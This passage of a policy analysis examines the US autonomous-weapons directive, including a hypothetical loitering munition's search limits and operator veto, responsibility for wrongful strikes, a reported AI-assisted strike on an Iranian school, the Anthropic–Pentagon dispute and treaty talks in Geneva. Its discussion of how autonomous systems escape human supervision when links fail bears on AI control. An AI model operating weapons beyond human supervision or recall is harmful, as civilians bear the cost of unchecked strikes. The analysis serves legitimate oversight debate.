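The crew programs the munition to attack only the two approved models and to stop searching at 3.10, when it will dive into an empty stretch of sea. The commander also requires it to stop searching if it loses contact with its operator for five minutes. The directive does not require this, because an autonomous weapon may keep searching without a radio link as long as it stays within its intended time and area.

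#### What the operator can stop

The operator's screen shows the munition's position and status, and displays an alert when the munition matches a signal. Impact comes about a minute after the match, and the operator can abort until the last ten seconds. The operator can also end the whole search while the link works.

At 2.50 the weather turns and the air raid is cancelled. The enemy's air-defence radars are still lawful targets, but the commander had accepted some risk to the farms because destroying a radar would protect the raid, and that benefit is gone. In a similar ICRC example, loitering weapons attack radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system. The ICRC accepts that a commander may then judge the value of each strike in light of the whole attack. Once the larger attack is cancelled, the commander has to judge again whether hitting a radar tonight is worth the danger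 to civilians, and may have to recall the munition.

If jamming had cut the link at 2.45, nobody could have recalled the munition. The five-minute rule would have ended its search at 2.50. Without that rule, it would have kept searching for another 20 minutes, even though the raid it was meant to support was no longer coming.

#### When the commander needs a new approval

The commander could move the square 30 km along the same empty coast, or extend the search to 55 minutes, without new approval from Washington. After either change, the staff would have to reassess the civilians, transmitters and decoys.

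Searching over the capital would be different, because the officials approved the munition for sea and thinly populated land. So would adding ships' radars to the library, since that changes the intended targets. Sending the munition over a city would be inconsistent with its testing and approval, and so with the combatant commander's own duty, even if its code were unchanged. That duty is a better basis for objecting than the directive's rule on repeat reviews, which is about modified versions of approved weapons and might be read as letting an unmodified munition go anywhere.

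### One approval per strike, or limits alone

Armed forces could run this mission under a rule that requires a person to approve each strike, or under one that only limits time, area and target type. The table shows each rule separately, with no option to recall the weapon under the second.

| What happens | A person approves each strike | Only time, area and target type have limits |
|---|---|---|
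| A real radar transmits from an empty field | The munition attacks once the operator agrees, if the radar is still transmitting | The munition attacks at once |
| The enemy jams the link | The munition cannot attack | The munition keeps searching until 3.10 |
| A decoy transmits from a clinic in a village | The operator may refuse if a map or another sensor shows the clinic | The munition attacks |
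| The raid is cancelled at 2.50 | The operator can refuse every later strike | The munition may still attack until 3.10 |
| A listed radar transmits from the harbour | The operator might approve it | The munition cannot attack, because the harbour is outside the area |

The munition has no camera, so an operator who must approve each strike sees only a signal match and coordinates. If the match is wrong, the operator has little chance of noticing. Ekelhof's pilot had no view of the target either, but could rely on people who had checked the compound. The operator's approval would be a better check if somebody at headquarters first compared the coordinates with a current map of clinics, schools and known decoys. That takes time, and an enemy crew may switch its radar off within minutes.

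A human decision is most useful when the purpose of the attack has changed, because the munition can't detect from a radar signal that the raid has been cancelled. Limits are most useful against dangers that the staff can identify beforehand, such as the harbour, and they still work if radio contact is lost.

The directive allows the commander to combine fixed limits with a veto while the link lasts, and there is a good case for doing so on a coast with farms. The ICRC goes further and wants a treaty that confines autonomous weapons to places without civilians or civilian objects and requires effective supervision. Under such a treaty, the farms alone would rule out this mission, although the same search over open sea might be acceptable.

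### Who answers for a wrongful strike

Ray Ramos led a platoon of Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, a Modern War Institute essay, Ramos (2026) describes the twentieth hour of a firefight in the mountains. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team both reported movement. He authorised them to fire, but they shot at the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that "it was my decision and my responsibility".

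Ramos argues that machines should inform such decisions but not make them, at least in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers have to infer which from the context. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace. The search over an empty coast is fairly similar to those settings, but a search over the town would be much more like the example of the child by the road.

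His story is poor evidence that people make fewer mistakes than machines. He had elite troops, air support and several sources that agreed, and he thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He believes AI is structurally incapable of this kind of judgment, but better systems could prove him wrong. The story is more persuasive about responsibility, because one person made the decision, knew who had made it, and could explain why.

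#### Sparrow's responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a sufficiently autonomous weapon would leave nobody in Ramos's position. He starts from the principle that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. In his view, respect for an enemy requires at least this, and grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

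Sparrow then imagines an aircraft run by an AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the machine has reasons of its own. He rejects each candidate for the blame:

- The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, it will also make choices that they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
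- The commander accepted a risk by launching it, as with artillery shells that may land off target. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders no longer determine what it does, and punishment would be unfair.
- The machine can't be responsible unless people could punish it. Sparrow thinks punishment requires a capacity to suffer that would move us as human suffering does, and he saw no such machine even on the drawing board.

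He concludes that using such a weapon would be unethical. He compares the weapon to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to be blamed themselves.

He thinks requiring a person to approve each shot would help only in the short to medium term, because faster combat and vulnerable radio links would push armies to drop the requirement. Even before then, the person approving might depend on an AI's picture of the target, so it would be unclear who was responsible if that picture was wrong.

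By Sparrow's own account, this argument doesn't apply to the radar-hunting munition. He wrote that existing autonomous weapons were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray, and that the commander remains responsible for those. The munition matches signals against a fixed library, so it doesn't choose targets for reasons of its own.

#### The reply from the law of war

The department's Law of War Manual, its authoritative legal guidance for military personnel, assigns the duties of distinction and proportionality to people, never to weapons. The people who plan, order and carry out an attack are therefore responsible for meeting those duties, whether or not a machine can be guilty.

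*Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* reports that a July 2023 revision expanded the manual's guidance on deciding whether a person or object is a lawful target. Attackers must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise. A commander who sent the munition into the square without asking about the harbour could not reasonably blame the software if it hit a fishing boat.

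Command responsibility, a separate doctrine, makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. It applies to a weapon only by analogy, since a munition isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime. But a commander who learns that a munition hit two civilian radars last week, and launches another without finding out why, has neglected a similar duty to supervise.

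Sparrow's point about fairness also has a direct answer. The ICRC compares using a weapon whose effects the user cannot understand, predict or explain to firing blind. On this view, the less predictable a weapon is, the more blame attaches to the decision to launch it, because the commander controlled that decision even if they could not control what the weapon did afterward.

#### Where the reply is weak

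The legal reply works best when somebody was careless, because the law judges commanders by the information reasonably available when they acted. Suppose two harmless transmitters on a farm happen to overlap and produce a pattern that looks like an air-defence radar, and the munition attacks and kills a family. Nobody has committed a crime if the testers had no reason to try that combination, the staff checked the area properly, and the operator saw what looked like a normal match.

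The United States could still compensate the relatives. A state can also be responsible for a violation by its forces even when no individual is guilty. But if everyone took all feasible precautions, there may have been no violation.

An ordinary shell with a hidden defect creates the same problem. Sparrow allows for accidents and objects only to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to hold someone responsible. The strength of the legal reply therefore depends on how often a weapon fails in ways nobody could have foreseen. Such failures should be rare for a munition with a fixed library. They may be more common for software that learns rules from examples, like the classifier that treated snow as a sign of wolves, because its makers may not know which rules it has learned.

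A different problem arises when the failure was foreseeable but the knowledge needed to foresee it was divided between people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is meant to prevent this. Perhaps a tester once saw two signals overlap and thought it too rare to report, while a planner knew about the farm's transmitters but not about the test. Together they knew enough to prevent the strike, yet neither was obviously reckless. As its main safeguard, the directive requires commanders and operators to understand the weapon's limits, which works only if the tester's observation reaches them.

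Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This partly answers Sparrow's objection, because it is less unfair to blame someone who has agreed to it, and that person would have a strong motive to keep search areas small. But agreeing to take the blame is different from having done something wrong. The dead family's relatives would learn who had accepted responsibility for the strike, but would have no better explanation of why it happened.

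The directive does not require anyone to accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. No clause makes the senior officials who approve a weapon personally answerable for a later strike. Under the department's AI principles, which the directive incorporates, its personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI, but the principles do not specify which of them would be answerable for harm to the family on the farm.

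## 2019 to 2026: how the review has been used and the fight over rewriting it

The senior review is the directive's strictest check on autonomous weapons. In 2019, seven years after the first directive, officials reportedly said that no weapon had yet needed it, and the department has disclosed little about its use since. Meanwhile, the armed forces have adopted AI software that does not require this review, and in June 2026 the president ordered a rewrite of the directive.

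### Few facts about the review

If there were no reviews in seven years, it may be because nobody in the department wanted to build an autonomous weapon outside the exemptions. Phalanx and Patriot, which can fire by themselves, were older than the directive and defended ships and bases. But the process may also have put people off. Horowitz says many officials mistook the directive for a ban, and Scharre says it wasn't clear how to request a review. A programme manager could also avoid a review by having an operator choose the targets, which made the weapon semi-autonomous.

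If the last explanation is right, the directive was a kind of success, because the prospect of a review kept humans choosing the targets. If confusion was the cause, the directive was delaying weapons that might have passed review. Either way, the record up to 2019 is no evidence of how well the three officials judge a weapon, because they had not yet judged one.

Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense about the 2023 revision thought its flow chart and working group had turned an "amorphous" process into one people could follow. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the revision was meant to give commanders and project managers a green light. A rise in reviews after 2023 might therefore mean that the department was building more autonomous weapons, or only that more programmes were following the rules.

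No such figures are public. In October 2023, DefenseScoop (2023), a military technology news site, reported that the department was staying quiet about its reviews of lethal autonomous weapons. Almost three years later, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons. The Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that senior officials had not confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

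The Replicator programme raised expectations that senior reviews would soon become more frequent. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense who had signed the 2023 directive, announced Replicator that August as a plan to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that the programme might force the Pentagon to decide sooner about weapons that kill without a human decision on each target. But a drone that flies, navigates and keeps formation by itself can still be semi-autonomous, as long as an operator picks what it attacks. The department could therefore have bought every Replicator drone without a senior review, so the size of the programme doesn't show how many reviews took place.

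To judge the review, an outsider would need to know how many weapons the officials had considered, how many they had refused or sent back, what conditions they had set, and how the approved weapons had performed afterwards. Refusals would be especially informative, because without knowing about them an outsider can't tell a demanding review from a formality.

### What Congress can find out

Congress has passed laws that give it more information than the public gets. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the department to tell Congress about changes to the directive. The act for 2025 requires a comprehensive report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 requires the department to notify the defence committees of any waiver of the senior review.

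According to a summary by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks AI legislation, the department must give notice of a waiver within 30 days. The notice must give the reasons for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the department expects the waiver to last. It may include a classified annex. The directive sets no expiry date for waivers, and nothing in the summary would end a waiver once the expected period is over.

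These reports go to the committees, and the law does not guarantee that anyone else will see them. A waiver could be a month old, and the weapon already in use, before Congress learns of it. Still, an official who has to explain waivers to Congress has a reason to grant fewer of them.

The quality of the reports depends on the tests behind them. The department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic trials of major weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office cut to 46 people, about half its staff. The Pentagon's budget request a year later would have cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

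The military services have their own test agencies and run most of the trials, so the cuts don't prove that testing has got worse. But a service that has spent years on a weapon wants it to pass, and the operational test office was there partly to check the service's conclusions. With half the staff, the office can't examine as many weapons as closely as before. The directive's checklists did not change when the staff left, so officials may now be signing the same approvals on less evidence.

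### Software that proposes targets

A military could attack mobile radars in at least two ways. In the first, the radar-hunting munition searches an area and attacks whatever matches its library. In the second, a program combines satellite images, intercepted signals and old intelligence files to list 200 suspected radars and command posts. An officer approves them one by one, and ordinary guided missiles strike them.

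Only the first needs senior review, although the second could strike far more places in a night. The second's missiles are semi-autonomous because an operator selected their targets. The program itself doesn't fire anything, so it may not count as part of a weapon system. In that case, even the directive's general rules on testing, controls and training don't apply to it.

The drafters' choice made sense for a missile, because a person who picks out a tank through a sight can notice if it is really a bus. But an officer approving the 150th line on a list may know only what the program displays. If the program has relied on a bad file, the officer's approval adds no information unless somebody checks the target against a separate, more recent source.

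In its 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States said that reflexive approval involves little or no judgment. By that standard, an officer who reflexively approves the list would fail the directive's core rule, assuming the rule covers the program. But failing the rule would not make the weapon autonomous or require the three officials to review it. The directive classifies a weapon by whether an operator selected the target, and it sets no minimum for how long the operator must look or what they must know.

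Other rules still apply. The law of war requires the people who approve a strike to take feasible steps to verify the target, and the department's AI principles cover software that isn't a weapon. But there is no outside check, before the program goes into use, on how often its suggestions are wrong and whether its users can tell when they are.

### The school in Minab

The American air campaign against Iran in 2026, Operation Epic Fury, made this gap a public issue. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from the Washington news organisation NOTUS, reports that the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran early in the war. The school was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Separately, the AI model Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours.

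These reports do not establish that an AI system proposed the school as a target. A model may have put the school on a list because of an old label, and a hurried officer may have approved it. But an analyst could instead have put the building on a target list years earlier, and the same mistake could have followed without AI. American aircraft have hit the wrong building because of bad records before. In 1999, for example, they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the CIA had mistaken for a Yugoslav arms agency.

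AI might also have contributed indirectly. If software let planners prepare attacks faster, they may have had less time to ask when somebody had last looked at each site. A thousand attacks in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular target, because many teams work at once and staffs prepare some targets long before a war. If 100 teams had shared the work equally, each would have had ten attacks to prepare, with nearly two and a half hours for each.

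Critics at a hearing in Washington on 16 September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). That warning is plausible whether or not it explains the strike on the school. To determine what caused the strike, investigators would need records of who or what proposed the building as a target, which files they used, and who checked them.

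Whether the directive could have helped depends on that answer. The checklist for fielding an autonomous weapon includes a way to detect changes in the data the weapon relies on. If targeting software had to pass the same check, somebody would have to find out how old its records were and what it did with stale ones. But if human analysts made the mistake by relying on an old database, a stricter directive on autonomy would have made no difference, and the remedy would be to recheck targets before striking them.

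In either case, another approval alone would not have been enough, because an approver who consulted the same outdated record would also have seen a military facility.

### Anthropic and "all lawful purposes"

Just before the war, the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, over whether its models could run fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service traces the dispute to July 2025 contracts in which the department agreed to pay Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each for advanced AI. According to news reports, the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly asked how the department had been using the model, and officials worried that the company might try to restrict its use.

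The department then asked AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was reportedly willing to loosen its policies but refused two uses, mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current models "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not object to such weapons in principle, and said they might prove critical to national defence.

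On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth directed the department to designate the company a supply chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it, allowing up to six months to move to other products. Anthropic went to court on 9 March. A district court in California granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but a federal appeals court in Washington denied the company's request for a stay on 8 April. The Congressional Research Service describes that denial as undoing the injunction.

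On reliability, the two sides may not have been far apart. The department was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon. The directive would have required it to test such a weapon realistically and, unless the weapon was exempt, to get senior officials' approval. Amodei's concern about reliability is close to the question those officials are supposed to ask.

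The harder disagreement was about who should answer it. A military has good reasons not to let a supplier decide. The supplier may not know the mission, it isn't accountable to voters, and its refusal in the middle of a war could lead to deaths. But the department's procedure gives little assurance to a supplier that doubts its model can do the job. Officials can waive the review, outsiders can't see the results, and the department can rewrite the whole directive without a vote.

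OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at about the same time and published the clause on weapons. The clause prohibits using OpenAI's system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. It also cites Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023, for the rule that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must be rigorously tested before deployment.

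The first part of the clause is less strict than it sounds because it applies only where another rule already requires human control, and the directive does not generally require a person to control each engagement. An autonomous weapon that had passed senior review would comply with the directive, so the clause would not obviously forbid using OpenAI's system to run it. Anthropic had wanted its limit to hold even when the department's rules allowed the weapon.

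The date in the clause may matter more. OpenAI said the contract cites the rules in force at the time, so the department would have to follow them even if it changed them later. That reading is reasonable for the sentence about testing, which cites one edition of the directive. It is less certain for the sentence about human control, which refers to department policy in general. If a new directive relaxed that policy, OpenAI and the department could disagree about which version applied.

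### "Always in the loop"

While the department insisted on freedom to use AI for any lawful purpose, it also assured the public that people remained in charge. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that, according to Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

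The directive doesn't say this. Its senior review exists to approve weapons that attack without an operator choosing each target. The Congressional Research Service had addressed the same misunderstanding two months earlier, writing that the requirement for human judgment "does not mean that such systems are operating with a human in the loop".

The official may have been using the phrase loosely. If the "critical operational decision" is whether to deploy a weapon, a person does make it. But in that sense, even a weapon that chooses its own targets for an hour with no radio link has a human in the loop, which most people would not expect the phrase to mean.

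The official may have meant that, in practice, the armed forces have so far kept an operator involved in every attack. Even then, "in the loop" in its ordinary sense would not describe the operators of a Phalanx gun or a Patriot battery in automatic mode, who are "on the loop".

If the literal version were true and a person always approved each attack, the department's quarrel with Anthropic would also be harder to explain, because the department would have given up nothing in practice by accepting the company's limit on fully autonomous weapons. It might still have objected to a supplier setting conditions of any kind. But it also wanted to keep the option of using such weapons, which the directive allows it to do.

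A legislator who takes the slogan to mean that policy already guarantees a human decision on every target has little reason to ask about operating limits, test results or waivers. Those are the safeguards that would matter once a weapon was choosing targets by itself.

### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump signed the memorandum ordering the rewrite on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers AI across the military and intelligence agencies, and only one sentence concerns Directive 3000.09. That sentence sets the 90-day deadline and the yearly review, and it requires the update to keep pace with AI, respect the chain of command, and be consistent with the memorandum's general policy.

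That policy has four parts. *Adoption* means removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". *Adaptation* means using commercial and open-source AI. *Assurance* requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. *Accountability* mainly concerns free speech, privacy and unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obligations in these areas.

The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment". Its nearest equivalent is controllability, defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This is stricter than the directive in one way, since a weapon that has lost its radio link can't be monitored or corrected. But it is also looser, because corrective action can come after the harm, as when a commander grounds a type of drone after it has hit the wrong convoy.

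The memorandum also addresses the problem the Anthropic dispute exposed, though it doesn't name the company. Agencies must make sure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Exceptions can last no more than a year. Suppliers will therefore have less room to add their own limits, whatever the new directive requires.

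None of this determines what happens to the senior review. Officials could argue for abolishing it as an unnecessary barrier, or for keeping it by citing the requirement for rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. The memorandum also orders a classified annex, so some of the reasoning may never become public.

#### Whether the update exists

The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. In mid-August, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still gave the date of 3000.09 as 25 January 2023. There appear to have been no news reports of a replacement by early December. This does not prove that the department missed its deadline, because it could have finished a text without publishing it, or told only the congressional committees.

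It is still unclear whether the department has issued the update, and nothing is known about what it would change. The January 2023 version is the latest publicly known version.

#### Senator Gallego's questions

The speed of the rewrite worried Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a former Marine. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) sent Hegseth a letter with six questions and asked for answers by 26 June. He wanted to know how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by software that recommends targets. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon office for drones, had any staff assigned to preventing civilian harm.

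His most original argument is that an accident could end American access to bases abroad. The United States depends on allies who let it station troops and fly over their territory. If an autonomous weapon killed civilians in one of those countries, the government there might withdraw permission. An enemy could deliberately try to cause such an accident by feeding false signals to a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry.

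This gives the department a selfish reason to protect people it might otherwise neglect. Gallego argues that some bystanders matter to American power because their governments host American forces. The argument gives the department less reason to protect civilians in enemy territory, such as the children at the school in Minab.

Gallego had not received a reply when NOTUS spoke to him the following week. In his letter, he says the existing directive requires "rigorous procedures" and asks the department not to weaken them. Critics who had called the 2023 text too permissive now had reason to defend it, since the next version might be weaker.

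### Two proposals for the definitions

Others hoped the rewrite would deal with software that proposes targets. In the more ambitious proposal, published by CSIS, Bondar and Mande called for treating targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. Regulation, doctrine, tactics and training would then have to reflect the new definition.

This would have a limited effect on the program with 200 suspected targets. As part of a weapon system, the program would come under the directive's rules on realistic testing, clear controls and training, and somebody would have to measure how often it proposed a school or a clinic. But it would still be semi-autonomous as long as an officer approved each target, so it would avoid the senior review. To require that review, the department would also have to change the exemption, perhaps by sending any program that proposes targets on a large scale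 to the three officials.

But a broad definition could also count staff officers' maps, databases and planning tools as parts of a weapon, because they all affect which targets a commander chooses. The working group could then have hundreds of programs to consider and less time for the dangerous ones. The definition could instead cover only software that names specific targets, which would include the program with the list and exclude a weather forecast.

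Just Security argued in July that the definitions needed an update, not an overhaul. Its case for keeping the present structure is clearest for a missile or a drone, where it makes sense to ask whether a person selected the target. The structure works less well in edge cases, such as target groups that scatter or AI agents that draft plans. A narrower update could deal with those cases without reclassifying weapons the department has already approved.

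The narrower course is probably enough for the munitions themselves, but it is less convincing for software that generates targets. Even a clear definition of "selected by an operator" would leave such software outside the senior review if a quick click counted as selecting.

### The Senate's version

Congress could take the decision away from the department by putting the rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill on 10 June, five days after the president's order. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require personnel to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" and would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. It would also make the directive's review process law.

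Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, and Chris Coons had introduced much of the text two days earlier, and the Republican majority accepted it. In its draft, the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology and largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons.

Under the draft, systems would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
- include ways to intervene or shut them down
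- have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
- give the people in charge adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection
- comply with the law of war, treaties, rules of engagement and department policy

If "allow for supervision" means that an operator must be able to step in at any moment, the requirement goes well beyond the directive, which lets an autonomous weapon keep searching when its radio link is jammed. The radar-hunting munition would have to end its search as soon as the link failed, and the unattended mode of the imaginary air-defence battery would be illegal. Hardly anything would change if the phrase means only that the weapon must have a radio and an off switch.

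The record-keeping requirement is easier to interpret and may be the most useful. After a strike like the one on the school, investigators could look up what the system had proposed and why. The draft also sets up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A record of Patriot's near misses in 1991 would have given Hawley's warnings more weight.

The draft also covers software that is not a weapon. According to NOTUS, it would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not spell out what that judgment involves. The list of required features only partly clarifies this. It describes what a machine must let a person do but includes little about how much that person must know or how long they must spend, so an officer who approves 200 targets in ten minutes might satisfy it.

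The committee's draft is more definite about nuclear weapons, banning the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate one. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons.

Another provision, from the Democrat Mark Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton, would direct the Pentagon to study how AI affects the skills of its personnel, according to the Arms Control Association. The army's cuts to Patriot training are one reason to want such a study.

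Turning the directive into law would make it harder to weaken, but also harder to update. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months. Horowitz was not worried about the rewrite because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress could usefully put into law that a human makes the decision to use force. Congress could largely accommodate both views by writing that principle, the duty to keep records and the need for approval into law, and letting the department revise its test methods every year.

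The House Armed Services Committee had approved a less detailed version on 5 June. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave most of the choices to the Pentagon. The Arms Control Association's magazine wrote in its July/August issue that the rules faced an uncertain path through the full Congress. They were still committee proposals then and did not bind the Pentagon.

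### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth has meanwhile been reorganising the people who buy and use drones. In July he ordered that one manager, reporting directly to the department's leadership, take charge of unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September, he announced the planned Autonomous Warfare Command at a Marine Corps base in Virginia.

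A team called Project Agincourt is setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the team's memo of 30 November. The Pentagon is to choose a commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin limited operations by 1 October 2027. The command's mission is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". None of the milestones Vincent reports concerns Directive 3000.09.

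The plan could still change how the directive works, because Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities". The services and the combatant commands now share responsibility for the steps below the senior review. If the new command both bought drones and led operations with them, one four-star officer could be responsible for most of those steps.

Lessons from the field could reach designers and trainers faster if they all worked for the same commander. But that commander would also judge whether the tests and training were good enough, while under pressure to deploy drones quickly and cheaply. This would make independent testers more important at a time when the Pentagon is cutting their numbers.

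Congress must authorise any new combatant command, so legislators can set conditions, such as separate testing or regular incident reports. The Senate committee's draft already included a robotics and autonomous systems command with duties ranging from joint training to operations. But the memo of 30 November says that without legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so part of the new structure could be in place before Congress has agreed on any rules for it.

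## 2019 to November 2026: judgment and control in the Geneva treaty talks

Anything Congress writes into law will bind only American forces. Wider rules would need a treaty, and states have been discussing one in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW has five protocols, each restricting one kind of weapon, such as mines or blinding lasers, and a sixth could restrict autonomous weapons.

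The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The same rule applies to the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which drafts proposals and consists mostly of national delegations. By November 2026 nearly 100 states supported a binding treaty or were open to one, but the parties still had not agreed to negotiate one.

### From guiding principles to proposed bans

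In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, which affirm that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use them. Under the newest principle, "human-machine interaction" could take "various forms" at "various stages of the life cycle" of a weapon, as long as the weapon's use was lawful.

This is close to the American approach, since design, testing and activation are all stages in a weapon's life. But the principles aren't binding, and they set no minimum for what a person must decide at any stage. The radar-hunting munition that searches a coast for 40 minutes could satisfy them unchanged.

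The ICRC made a firmer proposal in May 2021. It called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended human supervision, the ability to intervene, and limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which armed forces could use them.

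The ICRC's concern, explained in a 2026 paper, is that once an autonomous weapon is active, its surroundings trigger the strikes, so the user cannot determine in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when or where. The ICRC says tight limits reduce this uncertainty but do not remove it.

The ICRC's proposal would allow the munition to target air-defence radars, because they are military by nature, but would not allow it to search an area that includes the farms along the coast.

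Many countries hoped that the CCW's review conference in December 2021 would move towards a ban. The Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn (2021) reported in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* that the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel were among the states opposed, and that the consensus rule allowed them to block it.

### The American declaration

The United States offered a voluntary alternative in 2023, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. More than 50 states have endorsed it. They commit to having senior officials oversee the most consequential military uses of AI, testing systems throughout their life cycles, and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Their personnel should use "appropriate care", a phrase also in the directive.

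A weapon that had passed the American senior review would already meet most of these commitments, so the declaration would add few requirements for it. The declaration could matter, though, in a country with no review process of its own. An early version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final text of November 2023 left this out.

The United States has since become warier even of voluntary agreements. In late 2025 it voted against a UN resolution on military AI, having supported a similar one a year earlier. It objected to starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In February 2026 the United States and China both declined to sign a non-binding declaration at a summit in Spain, and only 35 of the 85 countries there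 signed, as Pandey (2026) reported in *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*.

### A phrase that combined both standards

In November 2023, the CCW's parties told the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". This let delegations discuss rules without agreeing to make them a treaty. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, collected proposals in a draft known as the rolling text and revised it over the next two and a half years.

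The draft's central phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It combined "judgement", the word the Americans preferred, with "control", the word critics preferred, and let the amount of human involvement vary with the circumstances. The version of 8 November 2024 would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons without such judgement and control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

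In later drafts, the phrase described a duty. The 18 December version of CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) included it among the rules for using autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that placing it there did not make clear that a weapon without such control should be banned.

The difference would matter for a weapon that could search for a month with no way to recall it. Under a duty, an army could keep the weapon and promise to use it only for short searches, but a ban on weapons that inherently lack control might force the army to give it up. Human Rights Watch cared less about the standard's name and was willing to accept either "meaningful human control" or the draft's longer phrase.

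### Agreement on limits, disagreement on who sets them

By 2023 both camps accepted much the same limits on autonomous weapons. The expert group agreed by consensus in its May report that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target such a weapon can engage and how long, where and at what scale it operates. The US directive had required limits on time and area since January.

Some critics had been moving in the same direction. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) argued that rules about target profiles could help preserve meaningful human control. A target profile is the set of conditions under which a weapon applies force, such as the radar-hunting munition's library of two radar models. Restricting the profile is a form of system-level control.

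The table compares how the main wordings apply to the munition. The last column is an inference, since none of these texts discusses this example.

| Wording | Where it comes from | Could the munition search the coast? |
|---|---|---|
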